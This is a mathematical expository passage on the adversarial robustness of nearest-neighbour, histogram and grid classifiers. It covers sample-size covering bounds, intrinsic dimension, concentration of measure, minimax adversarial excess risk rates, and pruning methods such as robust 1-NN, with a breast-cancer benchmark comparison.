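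The last column of the table is larger because an attacker can search for a place with no training point nearby. A training point near x gives only the bound (D − τ)/2. The better bound, D − τ, needs training points near every place the attacker can reach. If the cube is divided into m cells with diagonals no longer than τ, and every cell contains a training point, then every location has a training point within τ. The probability that a given cell is empty is at most e^(−n/m), so the probability that at least one cell is empty is at most m·e^(−n/m). This bound is at most 0.1% when n is at least m log(1000m). In the plane, 225 cells are enough, and the formula gives about 2,800 training points.

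The grid argument overstates the cost. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, worked out how far the worst-covered location is from a random sample. They call this distance the covering radius. Their general bound also adds up the probabilities that small balls are empty, and it shows that order τ^(−d) log(1/τ) random points cover a d-dimensional region to within τ. For the unit cube with d ≥ 2, they found the exact limit. When n is large, the average covering radius is approximately

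( 2^(d−1) log n / (d·v_d·n) )^(1/d),

where v_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In ten dimensions, an average covering radius of 0.1 takes about 5.9 trillion points according to this formula. That is far fewer than 47 quadrillion, although an average of 0.1 is also a weaker requirement than a 99.9% chance of being below 0.1.

Most of the 5.9 trillion points are needed because of the cube's boundary. Only 1/512 of a small ball centred on an edge of the ten-dimensional cube lies inside the cube, so locations on an edge have few data points nearby. A closed ten-dimensional surface, which has no edges, would need about 99 billion points for the same total volume.

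Reznikov and Saff note that random points have a covering radius only a factor of order (log n)^(1/d) larger than the best possible arrangement, so placing the training points carefully would reduce the radius by at most that factor. Their upper bound requires every small ball around a possible input to hold some minimum share of the data. If part of the support has almost no data, the covering radius stays large however well the sample covers the rest.

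### A guarantee for any distribution

Theorem A.2 of Wang and colleagues replaces the fixed distance τ with the probability radius r_p(x′), the distance from x′ within which a share p of the data lies. It applies to the noise-free version of the strict interior, where every point that could be among the k nearest neighbors has the same label as x, even after an attack moves x by less than r. For any fixed k and p > 0, once n is large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, k-NN has a robustness radius of at least r at all these inputs.

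The proof also shows how large n has to be. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ball that holds a share p of the distribution contains at least k training points, provided that

p ≥ k/n + (C₀/n) · ( d log n + log(1/δ) + √( k (d log n + log(1/δ)) ) ),

where C₀ is a constant. The k nearest neighbours of x′ then lie within r_p(x′) and all have the right label. The term k/n is the share that would hold k training points on average. The other terms allow for bad luck in the sample and for the attacker's freedom to choose among all balls. Up to a constant factor, the condition holds once n reaches (k + d log n + log(1/δ))/p.

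The value of C₀ is not stated, so the figures here assume C₀ = 1 for illustration. With 10,000 training points uniform on the unit square and δ = 0.05, the smallest p that satisfies the condition is 0.0027 for k = 1 and 0.017 for k = 100. Away from the edges of the square, the corresponding probability radii are 0.03 and 0.07. An input must therefore be at least r + 0.03 from the other class when k = 1 and r + 0.07 when k = 100, so with noise-free labels a larger k only weakens the guarantee.

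The dimension d appears in the condition only through d log n. This is consistent with the enormous numbers in the table because the condition fixes a share of the data, not a distance. In ten dimensions, the same 10,000 points and k = 1 give p ≈ 0.011, but a ball with that volume has a radius of 0.58, more than half the width of the cube. The theorem is still true, but if each class occupies half the cube, the interior it applies to contains no inputs.

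The probability radius also handles gaps in the data. In the example with no data between 0.3 and 0.7, suppose the data are uniform outside the gap and p = 0.05. For an attacked input x′ inside the gap, the ball around x′ must extend 0.03 past the edge of the nearer class to contain 5% of the data. This ball does not reach the other class as long as x′ is above 0.515. The theorem therefore guarantees a robustness radius of 0.185 at 0.7, the same as the triangle bound.

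Wang and colleagues follow the theorem with a corollary that gives an explicit sample size, but a sign error in solving a quadratic inequality makes the number wrong. For k = 5,000, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 in the plane, the printed formula gives 10,000 training points. A ball with a tenth of the data would then contain about 1,000 points, far short of the 5,000 neighbours required. The sample size must be at least about k/p, which is 50,000 here. The error does not affect the theorem, whose proof uses the condition above.

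### When the classes are well separated

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri studied the infinite-data limit for distributions whose two classes are more than 2r apart. They call these distributions "r-separated". A classifier that switches labels midway between the classes has astuteness 1 at radius r on such data.

A learning method is r-consistent if, for any small γ and ε, once n is large enough, its astuteness at radius r − γ is very likely to be within ε of the best astuteness that any classifier has at radius r. The definition allows the smaller radius because a finite sample may not locate the boundary exactly. For 1-NN, the gap bound shows how large γ has to be. If the classes are 2r apart and x has a training point within τ, the radius at x is at least r − τ/2. With r = 0.1, a training point within 0.02 is enough for a radius of 0.09.

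Their Theorem 12 gives a sufficient condition for any method that predicts by a weighted vote of the training labels, where the weights do not depend on the labels. Suppose an attacker can move a random input X to any x′ within distance a. For every b > a, the largest total weight the attacker can give to training points farther than b from x′ must tend to zero on average. If this condition holds, the method is r-consistent on every r-separated distribution.

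To see why this is enough, suppose the attacker moves X a distance r − γ to x′. The other class is more than 2r from X, so it is more than r + γ from x′. If training points farther than r from x′ hold less than half of the total weight, the other class also holds less than half and cannot win the vote.

Stone's theorem of 1977, the classical result on when such methods reach the accuracy of the Bayes classifier, has a similar condition only at X, whereas robustness needs it throughout the ball around X. Stone's theorem also has two conditions that are unnecessary here. One requires the weight of every training point to vanish, so that noisy labels average out. This rules out 1-NN, which gives all the weight to one point.

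Corollary 14 applies the theorem to show that k-NN is r-consistent on r-separated data whenever k/n tends to zero, including when k = 1. The proof is another covering argument, in which, for any γ, finitely many balls of radius γ contain all but a small share ε of the distribution. Each ball has positive probability, so it will eventually contain more than k training points. If X lies in one of these balls and the attacker moves it to a point x′ at most a away, all k nearest neighbours of x′ are within a + 2γ of it. Choosing γ small enough makes this distance less than b, so points farther away than b get no weight.

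This argument requires training points near most inputs, but not near every location. However, it does not give a sample size. The number of samples needed for each ball to contain k training points depends on the least likely ball, which may hold an extremely small share of the data in high dimensions.

### Why histograms fail

A method can have nearly perfect accuracy on separated data and still be easy to attack. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show this with a histogram classifier, which divides the space into cells and takes a majority vote in each. It starts with one large cube and splits any cell with too many training points into 2^d equal parts. Empty cells get a default label, say 0.

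In their example, class 1 is uniform on [0, 0.25) and class 0 is uniform on (0.5, 1]. With enough data, the histogram creates the cell [0.25, 0.5), which never receives a training point and keeps the default label. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because test inputs never fall there either. But an attacker who can move inputs by 0.1 can push anything between 0.15 and 0.25, which is 40% of class 1, into the empty cell. If both classes are equally common, the astuteness at radius 0.1 is 0.8, and more data will not raise it.

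Changing the default label to 1 would protect class 1 but expose the class 0 inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, giving an astuteness of 0.9. The boundary of the 1-NN rule, however, approaches 0.375, the middle of the gap, so in the limit every input has a radius of at least 0.125.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also ran a small simulation with two noiseless, interlocking half-moons, one for each class, more than 0.2 apart in the maximum norm. They computed the exact astuteness at r = 0.1 for growing training sets. It approached 1 for 1-NN and 0.5 for the histogram.

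The histogram does worse here than in the one-dimensional example, probably because noise-free half-moons are thin curves in the plane. As the training set grows, the cells shrink and more of the space beside the curves is empty. A perturbation can then move almost any input from the class without the default label into an empty cell, where it is misclassified. Inputs from the other class are still classified correctly in empty cells, which would explain a limit of one half. So more data can make a classifier less robust even if the classes are far apart and the labels have no noise.

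### Data on thin surfaces

The half-moons are a simple case of data on a manifold, a curve or surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Many researchers believe that images and other real data lie close to such surfaces. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, asked how densely one must sample a manifold to make a classifier robust. Their attacker can move any point on the manifold a distance ε in any direction, including off the manifold, where there are no training points.

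In their model, each class has its own manifold. Let 2R be the separation distance, the shortest distance between the manifolds of different classes. Suppose every point of the manifolds has a training point of its own class within τ. Their Theorem 2 states that 1-NN classifies every attacked input correctly if

τ ≤ 2(R − ε).

The attacked input is within ε + τ of a training point of its own class and at least 2R − ε from every other class. The guarantee therefore holds when ε + τ < 2R − ε, or equivalently ε < R − τ/2. This is the same gap bound as before, applied to all inputs at once, and it holds for the Euclidean, sum and maximum norms.

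The number of training points needed now depends on the dimension of the manifold, because only the manifold needs covering. One of the paper's test datasets has two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, so R = 1. Guaranteeing a radius of 0.9 requires a training point within 0.2 of every point on the circles. By Reznikov and Saff's formula for closed curves, about 370 points drawn uniformly at random from the circles achieve this on average. The number is the same whether the circles lie in a plane or in 500-dimensional space, because the extra coordinates do not affect which training point is nearest.

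Neural networks, by contrast, became steadily less robust in the paper's early experiments as the number of surrounding dimensions increased. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained these small networks on 1,000 random points from each circle. With ordinary training, nothing determines the network's labels away from the circles.

Training a network on adversarially perturbed copies of each input does not fully solve this, because it only controls the labels in balls around the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for a fixed number of training points, these balls fill a vanishing share of the manifold's neighborhood as the dimension of the surrounding space grows. By contrast, when the manifold is densely sampled, the Voronoi cells of 1-NN extend far from it in the perpendicular directions.

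This saving can be calculated for two parallel flat sheets a distance of 2 apart. Away from the edges of the sheets, an attacked input at height ε above one sheet is at most √(ε² + τ²) from a training point on that sheet and at least 2 − ε from the other sheet. So 1-NN is correct if τ ≤ 2√(1 − ε). A learner that is reliable only within distance 1 of each training point needs τ ≤ √(1 − ε²). The first limit is always at least √2 times the second, so if the sheets have s dimensions, the second learner needs at least of order 2^(s/2) times as many training points, which is the ratio in their Theorem 3. For s = 20, this is about 1,000.

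The same calculation shows that Theorem 2 can require more data than necessary. For ε = 0.9, it requires τ ≤ 0.2, but τ = 0.63 is enough on the parallel sheets. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their general condition is pessimistic for some manifolds.

### The effect of intrinsic dimension

Real data rarely lie exactly on a smooth surface, but we can measure how many dimensions they seem to have near a point. If doubling the radius of a small ball around that point multiplies the share of data inside it by 2^ℓ, then ℓ is the local intrinsic dimension. For data spread evenly over a flat s-dimensional surface, ℓ equals s. Halving τ requires 2^ℓ times as much data, which is about a billion times as much if ℓ = 30.

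A high intrinsic dimension also makes the order of neighbours less stable. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* that 1-NN becomes easier to subvert as ℓ increases. An attacker needs a smaller change, on average, to turn a more distant neighbour of a test point into its nearest neighbour. *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to searches that return a ranked list of similar items.

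This happens because in high dimensions the near neighbours are all at similar distances. The number of points within distance t grows as t^ℓ, so the nearest neighbour is typically about (1/100)^(1/ℓ) times as far away as the 100th. The table gives the gap between these two distances, which the attacker has to close, as a share of the distance to the 100th neighbour. The last column gives the triangle bound when the 99 nearest neighbours have the same label as x and the 100th has a different one.

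| Intrinsic dimension ℓ | Distance ratio, nearest to 100th | Gap to close | Triangle bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 90% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 60% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 37% | 18% |
| 30 | 0.86 | 14% | 7% |

An input x surrounded by 99 neighbours of its own class is safe in two dimensions, but in thirty dimensions the triangle bound certifies only 7% of the distance to the first neighbour from another class. The plane bound would be somewhat larger, by about 40% if the two training points lie in perpendicular directions from x.

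These are typical values, and actual neighbourhoods vary. *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality* (Furon, 2020) derives the full distribution of the gap when an attacker moves a stored point straight towards the query. The result contradicts a theorem in Amsaleg et al. (2020) that any change slightly larger than the typical value is certain to succeed. By Furon's formula, a change of exactly the typical size moves the 100th neighbour into first place only about 37% of the time, whatever the value of ℓ.

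Furon found that the formula closely fit six large datasets, four of which had a billion points each. The intrinsic dimension had little to do with the number of coordinates. It was often above 30 for image features with 2,048 coordinates, but often below 5 for three datasets with about 100 coordinates. A dataset with thousands of coordinates may therefore be much easier to cover than a uniform cube with as many coordinates, although 30 dimensions are still far too many to cover finely.

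A 1-NN classifier can still be robust in high dimensions if its classes are well separated. The analyses of neighbour rankings don't rule this out, because they ignore labels. If the classes are separated by 2R, every point is at least 2R from the other class, however similar the other distances are, and the radius still approaches at least R as the training set grows. The intrinsic dimension only determines how slowly this happens. With classes 2 apart, reducing τ from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the guaranteed radius only from 0.8 to 0.9, but for data with 30 intrinsic dimensions it takes about a billion times as many training points.

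## How much of the data lies too near a boundary to protect?

Even a classifier that finds the exact boundary between two classes can't protect inputs within an attacker's reach of that boundary. The number of such inputs depends on the boundary's shape and on where the data lie.

Suppose one class evenly fills a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and the other class begins just outside. Shrinking the ball to radius 0.9 multiplies its volume by 0.9^d, so the outer layer of thickness 0.1 contains a fraction 1 − 0.9^d of the first class. That fraction is 19% in 2 dimensions, 65% in 10 and 93% in 25. University of Houston's *Introduction to High Dimensional Data* gives the bound that a layer of thickness ε contains at least 1 − e^(−εd) of the volume.

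If the two classes instead share the ball and a plane through its centre separates them, fewer inputs are near the boundary.

| Dimension d | Share of the ball within 0.1 of its surface | Share within 0.1 of a plane through the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 13% |
| 10 | 65% | 25% |
| 25 | 93% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

In very high dimensions, even the flat boundary leaves almost no data far enough away to protect. The reason is concentration of measure, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes with a concentration function α(ε). If a set holds at least half the probability, at most a share α(ε) of the distribution lies farther than ε from it. So if a classifier gives each of two labels to half of the inputs, at most 2α(ε) of them can have a robustness radius above ε. For data spread uniformly over a high-dimensional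 sphere, α(ε) falls exponentially fast as ε grows, so no choice of boundary helps much.

### When these figures exaggerate the problem

Part of the increase in the table comes from keeping the attack size at 0.1 while the data's spread in each direction shrinks. In the 25-dimensional ball, a single coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.19, so an attack of 0.1 is more than half a standard deviation.

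In a standard Gaussian distribution, every coordinate has standard deviation 1, so about 8% of the data lies within 0.1 of a plane through the centre, whatever the dimension d. For a sphere that encloses half the data, the figure is about 11% in high dimensions. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, consider boundaries for which the share of Gaussian data within r of the boundary is at most Kr for every r. For balls, K is bounded by a constant that does not depend on d. For a region bounded by m planes, K is at most of order √(log m). For any convex region, it is at most of order d^(1/4), which is only 10 when d = 10,000.

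A learned classifier can have a complicated boundary even when the true boundary is simple. Lange and Vasilyan (2025) point out in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* that a standard method for learning a flat boundary outputs the sign of a polynomial, and that such classifiers can be very fragile. Their example is the sign of a product of many coordinates, which changes whenever one coordinate crosses zero. With 100 Gaussian coordinates, about 55% of inputs have at least one coordinate within 0.01 of zero, so an attacker can change their labels by moving them at most 0.01.

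The figures also rest on the assumption that data fill the space right up to the boundary. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives a counterexample on a sphere in 100 dimensions, with one class concentrated in a small patch and the other spread over the rest. A perturbation of 0.1 could change the label of any input in the patch. Most of the other class was safe until perturbations approached a quarter turn around the sphere, because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies about that far from any given point. The classifier was quite robust when both classes were concentrated.

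Photographs seem to be concentrated in a similar way. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* found that any two images from different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A boundary halfway between the classes would be at least 0.106 from every training image, while the usual attack changes each colour value by at most 0.031. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, the smallest separation was 0.094 after three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257 were removed. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), an early attempt to estimate concentration from real datasets, also concluded that concentration can't be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

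### Boundary susceptibility and the cost of an attack

The boundary susceptibility of a classifier f at radius r, written B_r(f), is the share of inputs whose label an attacker can change by moving them at most r. Lange and Vasilyan call the same quantity boundary volume. Zhang and colleagues proved that it accounts for nearly all of the extra error an attacker can cause.

They measure damage relative to the error rate of the Bayes classifier on unaltered inputs. The ordinary excess risk E₀(f) is the error rate of f minus the Bayes error rate. The adversarial excess risk E_r(f) is the error rate of f under attack, again minus the ordinary Bayes error rate. Their Theorem 2.1 states that for every classifier, distribution and radius,

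½ (E₀(f) + B_r(f)) ≤ E_r(f) ≤ E₀(f) + B_r(f).

In the proof, let a = |η(x) − 1/2| for each input x. The Bayes classifier is wrong at x with probability 1/2 − a, and a classifier that chooses the other label is wrong with probability 1/2 + a.

If the attacker can't change the label that f gives x, the excess error at x equals the ordinary excess error, which is 0 if f agrees with the Bayes classifier and 2a if it doesn't. Since x also adds nothing to the boundary susceptibility, the upper bound is exact in this case.

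If the attacker can change the label, both labels are within reach, so the attacker can always produce the wrong one. The error probability is then 1, and the excess is 1 − (1/2 − a) = 1/2 + a. The same input x contributes 1 to the boundary susceptibility and, if f disagrees with the Bayes classifier, 2a to the ordinary excess. These contributions sum to either 1 or 1 + 2a. Since a is between 0 and 1/2, the excess 1/2 + a is at least half of this sum and at most all of it. Averaging over all inputs proves the theorem.

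In the running example with η(x) = x, attacks of size 0.1 raise the error rate of the Bayes classifier from 0.25 to 0.36, so its adversarial excess risk is 0.11. The Bayes classifier has no ordinary excess risk and its boundary susceptibility is 0.20, so by the theorem its adversarial excess risk lies between 0.10 and 0.20. The classifier that always outputs 1 has no boundary, and its excess risk is 0.25 with or without an attack.

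There is also an exact formula, which adds the ordinary excess risk to the share of examples that f labels correctly but an attacker can make it mislabel. That share is 0.11 here. Computing it requires η, whereas the boundary susceptibility depends only on the decision regions and the distribution of inputs, so we can study the susceptibility with geometry alone. The factor of two doesn't matter when we ask how quickly the risk shrinks as n grows or r falls.

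### What the theory assumes about the data

Zhang and colleagues used this theorem to work out the smallest adversarial excess risk that any learning method can guarantee. This minimax risk is the best method's risk on the distribution hardest for it, so it depends on which distributions we allow. They make three main assumptions.

The label probability η must be smooth to some degree β. If β = 1, η changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. If β = 1/2, η may change in proportion to the square root of that distance, which is much faster over short distances. Values of β above 1 also restrict the derivatives of η. The smoothness may differ between coordinates.

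The margin condition limits how many inputs have nearly random labels. It requires that, for some exponent α > 0, the share of inputs where η is within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α. In the running example that share is 2t, so α = 1. If η crosses 1/2 more gradually, more inputs have nearly random labels. With η(x) = 1/2 + (2x − 1)|2x − 1|/4, for instance, the share is 2√t and α = 1/2.

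The strong density assumption requires the input density to lie between two fixed positive numbers throughout the unit cube. This rules out data on thin surfaces and empty gaps between classes, so the theory doesn't describe well-separated classes like those in the image datasets.

These conditions also constrain each other. If β = 1 and η crosses 1/2 inside the cube, it stays within t of 1/2 over a width of at least order t, which is impossible if α > 1. Zhang and colleagues exclude such combinations of α and β because η would then never cross 1/2, and a constant classifier would be ideal at every attack radius.

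### The best possible rate

When all coordinates have the same smoothness β, the minimax adversarial excess risk is of order

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(r).

The first term is the cost of learning from a finite sample. It is the rate that Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, established for ordinary classification. The attack term ψ(r) is

- r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)) if αβ < 1,
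- r log(e/r) if αβ = 1 and β > 1,
- r in the remaining cases.

The sample size doesn't appear in ψ(r). Zhang and colleagues showed that on the hardest distributions this term remains even for someone who knows η and μ exactly. The table gives some values for α = 1/2 and at least two dimensions.

| Smoothness β | Attack term ψ(r) | Factor by which it falls when r drops from 0.01 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
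| 1/2 | r^0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | r^0.75 | 5.6 |
| 2 | r log(e/r) | 7.1 |
| 3 | r | 10 |

Making the attacker ten times weaker makes the attack term ten times smaller when η is smooth, but shrinks it much less when η is rough.

In one dimension with β = 1 and α = 1/2, the two terms are n^(−1/2) and r^0.75, which are equal when r = n^(−2/3). For 10,000 training points this is about 0.002, ignoring constants. Below that radius the finite-sample term, n^(−1/2), is larger, and above it more data brings little improvement.

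If smoothness differs between coordinates, the attack term depends only on the roughest coordinate, while the sampling term depends on the harmonic mean of the smoothness across all coordinates. For example, if α = 1/2 and two coordinates each have smoothness 1/2, raising the smoothness of one to 3 improves the sampling term from n^(−0.25) to about n^(−0.35) but leaves the attack term at r^0.5.

The figures for the ball are consistent with an attack term whose exponent doesn't include the dimension, because a rate leaves out constant factors. For small r, the outer layer of the unit ball holds a share of about d·r, which grows linearly in r but 25 times as steeply in 25 dimensions as in one.

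### Erase or retain

The earlier argument for ignoring narrow intervals also gives a lower bound on the attack term. Suppose η is above 1/2 by h^β on a stretch of width h and below 1/2 by the same amount on a neighbouring stretch of the same width. Giving both stretches the same label adds 2h^(β+1) to the ordinary excess risk, while giving them different labels leaves a share of inputs of order r close enough to the label change for the attacker to move them across it. The added risk is therefore at least of order h^(β+1) or r, whichever is smaller.

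To find the hardest distribution, Zhang and colleagues set h = r^(1/(β+1)), which makes the two losses equal, then place as many of these regions side by side as the margin condition permits.

For example, let β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.0001. Then h = 0.01, and the loss per region is about 0.0001 with either choice. Inside the regions, η is within 0.01 of 1/2, and the margin condition limits such inputs to about √0.01, or 10%, of the data. About ten regions of width 0.01 can fit in that 10%, so the total loss is about 0.001, which is r^0.75.

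When αβ > 1, the margin condition allows so few small regions that they no longer dominate. A single place where η crosses 1/2 can leave probability mass of order r too near the boundary to protect, which gives the linear rate. In the borderline case αβ = 1 with β > 1, the hardest distribution has regions whose widths halve repeatedly as they approach a point. Each region wider than about r^(1/(β+1)) contributes unprotected mass of order r, and the number of such regions grows like log(1/r), which explains the logarithm.

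The grid classifier described earlier gives a matching upper bound when its cells are at least about r^(1/(β+1)) wide.

### Random perturbations do much less damage

Xing, Song and Cheng (2020), in *Predictive Power of Nearest Neighbors Algorithm under Random Perturbation*, studied k-NN when each test input moves a distance r in a random direction, and measured excess risk relative to the ordinary Bayes error rate. The smallest possible excess risk is of order r^(β(1+α)) or the usual sampling term, whichever is larger, and k-NN attains it with a suitable k. For β = 1 and α = 1/2, the perturbation term is r^1.5, compared with r^0.75 for a worst-case attack. At r = 0.01, these are 0.001 and 0.032.

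The running example shows where the difference comes from. The figures below are the Bayes classifier's excess risk, which we can calculate exactly for r up to 1/2.

| What moves the input | Excess risk | At r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A random step of size r to the left or right | r² | 0.01 |
| An attacker who knows η but not the true label | 2r² | 0.02 |
| An attacker who also knows the true label | r + r² | 0.11 |

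A random step can change the label only if the input is within r of the boundary. In that strip η is within r of 1/2, so choosing the wrong label raises the probability of error by at most 2r for each input. The strip's width is also proportional to r, so the total increase in error is at most of order r².

The attacker in the second row, from the appendix of Xing and colleagues' paper, always moves an input towards the label that is less likely there. Some inputs near the boundary already have the less likely label, and for them the attack turns an error into a correct prediction. These corrections nearly cancel the errors the attack causes, so the excess is still of order r², though it is larger than for random steps.

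An attacker who sees the true label can perturb only the inputs that are classified correctly, so every input in the strip ends up misclassified. The worst-case attacker also knows the trained classifier and can search for its isolated mistakes, whereas the other two perturbations do not depend on the training data.

Worst-case attacks therefore affect the rate at much smaller radii than random steps do. Under the smoothness conditions in Xing and colleagues' main theorem, random steps don't affect the rate until r reaches order n^(−2/(d+4)). With the corresponding values β = 2 and α = 1, the threshold for worst-case attacks is of order n^(−4/(d+4)). For 10,000 points in four dimensions, the two thresholds are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. So a k-NN classifier that tolerates sensor noise of a given size may be vulnerable to deliberate changes a tenth as large.

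Xing and colleagues also tested adding the same random noise to the training inputs as a remedy. They proved that for small perturbations this doesn't improve the excess risk of k-NN in the limit, and in their simulations it made the results slightly worse.

### How much accuracy robustness costs

Erasing small regions makes a classifier more robust but less accurate. Zhang and colleagues quantified this tradeoff for β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1 by calculating how small the adversarial excess risk can be when the ordinary excess risk is at most ε.

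The table shows the result for β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.01, assuming the sample is large enough that the sampling term is negligible. All constants are set to 1, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

| Budget ε for ordinary excess risk | Attack term |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 0.100 |
| 0.008 | 0.050 |
| 0.032 or more | 0.032 |

Between the two extremes, the attack term is r/ε^(1/3), so allowing eight times as much ordinary error halves it. Allowing more ordinary error than 0.032 doesn't help, because the classifier has already erased every region worth erasing.

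A classifier with the best possible ordinary rate may therefore have a suboptimal adversarial rate. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this in one dimension, with β = 1, α = 1/2 and attacks of size r = n^(−1/2). The best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8). If the ordinary excess risk must also have its best order, n^(−1/2), the adversarial excess risk can't shrink faster than n^(−1/3).

Both numbers follow from the cell width h. With enough data in each cell, the ordinary excess risk is of order h^1.5 and the boundary susceptibility is of order r/√h. Keeping the ordinary excess risk at n^(−1/2) requires h to be of order n^(−1/3), which makes the boundary susceptibility n^(−1/2) × n^(1/6) = n^(−1/3). The best width against attacks is √r = n^(−1/4), which lowers the boundary susceptibility to n^(−1/2) × n^(1/8) = n^(−3/8) but raises the ordinary excess risk to the same order.

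The penalty in this example is small. The two adversarial risks differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is about 1.5 for 10,000 examples and reaches 2 only at about 17 million. The factor still grows without limit as n increases, so no method can achieve both optimal rates for attacks in this range.

The conflict applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution satisfying the assumptions. It may not arise for a particular distribution, and it does not arise for the well-separated classes that the strong density assumption excludes.

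Lange and colleagues found no conflict when they used a different benchmark. For Gaussian data, their algorithm comes within ε of the accuracy of the best classifier whose boundary susceptibility is at most Kr at every radius r, and its own boundary susceptibility is of order Kr. But this benchmark includes only classifiers that are already robust, so the comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost by excluding the others. The algorithm is also impractical for high accuracy because its running time is at least of order d raised to a power of about K²/ε², and that power is about 100 when K = 1 and ε = 0.1.

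Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with 400 training points drawn using the gradual η given above for α = 1/2. They chose the cell width by its error on held-out data, either with or without an attack. When they chose it without an attack, boundary susceptibility rose sharply as the attack radius grew. When they chose it under attack, susceptibility was much lower and ordinary excess risk was only modestly higher.

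### The comparison on breast-cancer data

Zhang and colleagues turned this selection procedure into a practical method called ALPHA. It fits polynomials on grids with many different cell shapes and keeps the grid with the lowest error under attack on held-out data. It repeats this for 11 random splits of the training data and takes a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. The user doesn't need to know how smooth η is, and the method still achieves the best possible rate except in a borderline case.

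They compared ALPHA with four other methods on a dataset of 569 breast tumours, 357 benign and 212 malignant. The task was to tell the two apart from three measurements of cell nuclei (texture, area and smoothness). They replaced each measurement with its rank in the training set, scaled from 0 to 1. A change of 0.08 in one measurement therefore moves a tumour past about 8% of the training cases.

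All five methods were set to defend against attacks of size 0.08. The test errors in the table are averages over 17 attack sizes from 0 to 0.08 and over 100 random splits into 80% training and 20% test data.

| Method | Mean test error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA | 0.0635 | 0.0017 |
| Neural network trained on attacked inputs | 0.0679 | 0.0018 |
| Neural network trained with TRADES, which also penalises unstable predictions | 0.0701 | 0.0019 |
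| k-NN with a pruned training set | 0.0892 | 0.0022 |
| Robust 1-NN | 0.0961 | 0.0024 |

Yang and colleagues proposed pruned k-NN, and Wang and colleagues proposed robust 1-NN in 2018. ALPHA averaged about three fewer errors per 114-tumour test set than pruned k-NN, nearly four fewer than robust 1-NN, and only half an error fewer than the better neural network. ALPHA and the networks performed similarly under small attacks, and ALPHA did better under larger ones.

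The setting suits ALPHA because a grid works well with three measurements. With ten, halving each range would produce 1,024 cells for about 455 training cases. Ranking also spreads each measurement evenly between 0 and 1, which brings the data closer to the strong density assumption. The errors were estimated from a shared pool of attacks, not computed exactly, so the true adversarial errors may be higher.

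The two nearest-neighbour rules had higher errors at every attack size, including zero. Some of their disadvantage therefore comes from lower accuracy on unattacked data, which a larger robustness radius wouldn't fix.

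## What can be done where opposite classes lie close together?

The 1-NN rule has a small robustness radius wherever training points with different labels lie close together. Pruning addresses this by deleting training points until those with different labels are far apart, then running 1-NN on the rest.

The effect is clearest with flipped labels. In the earlier example, the true label is 1 everywhere on [0, 1], but labelling errors turn 100 of the 1,000 training labels into 0s, which leaves 1-NN with a radius of about 0.005. Suppose we delete as few points as possible so that differently labelled points are at least 0.2 apart. Keeping one flipped point in the middle of the interval would mean deleting about 360 correctly labelled points, so we delete all 100 flipped points instead. The 1-NN rule then outputs 1 everywhere, and its radius is infinite.

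If the classes really overlap, pruning opens a gap between them. Let s be the separation distance, the smallest distance between two kept points with different labels. If an input x has a kept point within τ, every kept point with the other label is at least s − τ from x. The triangle bound then gives

ρ(f, x) ≥ s/2 − τ.

At a kept point, τ is 0 and the radius is at least s/2, so guaranteeing a radius of r there requires a separation distance s of 2r.

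### Robust 1-NN

Wang and colleagues proposed the first of these methods, Robust 1-NN, in 2018. Their algorithm first marks some points that it must keep. They rejected the simpler option of keeping the largest separated subset of the training data because this subset can be unstable even when n is large. The user chooses a distance r, a margin Δ and a failure probability δ.

1. **Find confident labels.** For each training point, average the labels of its k nearest neighbours, where k = 3 log(2n/δ)/Δ². If the average is above 1/2 + Δ, the confident label is 1. If it is below 1/2 − Δ, the confident label is 0. Otherwise the point gets no confident label.
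2. **Protect points.** Protect a training point if its own label matches its confident label and every training point within r has the same confident label.
3. **Prune.** Find the largest subset that contains all the protected points and has no two differently labelled points within r of each other.
4. **Classify.** Run 1-NN on this subset.

Step 3 always has a solution, because protected points never conflict. If a protected point has label 1, every training point within r of it has confident label 1. If one of those points has label 0, its label differs from its confident label, so the algorithm doesn't protect it.

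In the running example with η(x) = x, suppose there are 100,000 training points, with r = 0.1, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Each vote uses about 4,560 neighbours, which lie within about 0.023 of the point. The confident label is 1 for points above about 0.6 and 0 for points below about 0.4. The algorithm therefore protects points above about 0.7 with label 1 and points below about 0.3 with label 0. It must delete a point at 0.8 with label 0 because protected points surround it. Between the protected regions, it deletes the fewest points by keeping 0s up to about 0.45 and 1s from about 0.55. The final rule switches labels near 0.5, as the Bayes classifier does.

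The vote in step 1 only has to be correct at the n training points, whereas ordinary k-NN needs a correct vote at every point an attacker can reach. The number of neighbours needed in step 1 therefore doesn't depend on the dimension. For n = 10,000, Δ = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, it is about 242. The earlier counting argument for ordinary k-NN gave 96 neighbours in the plane, but in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image it gives about 22,600, more than the whole training set.

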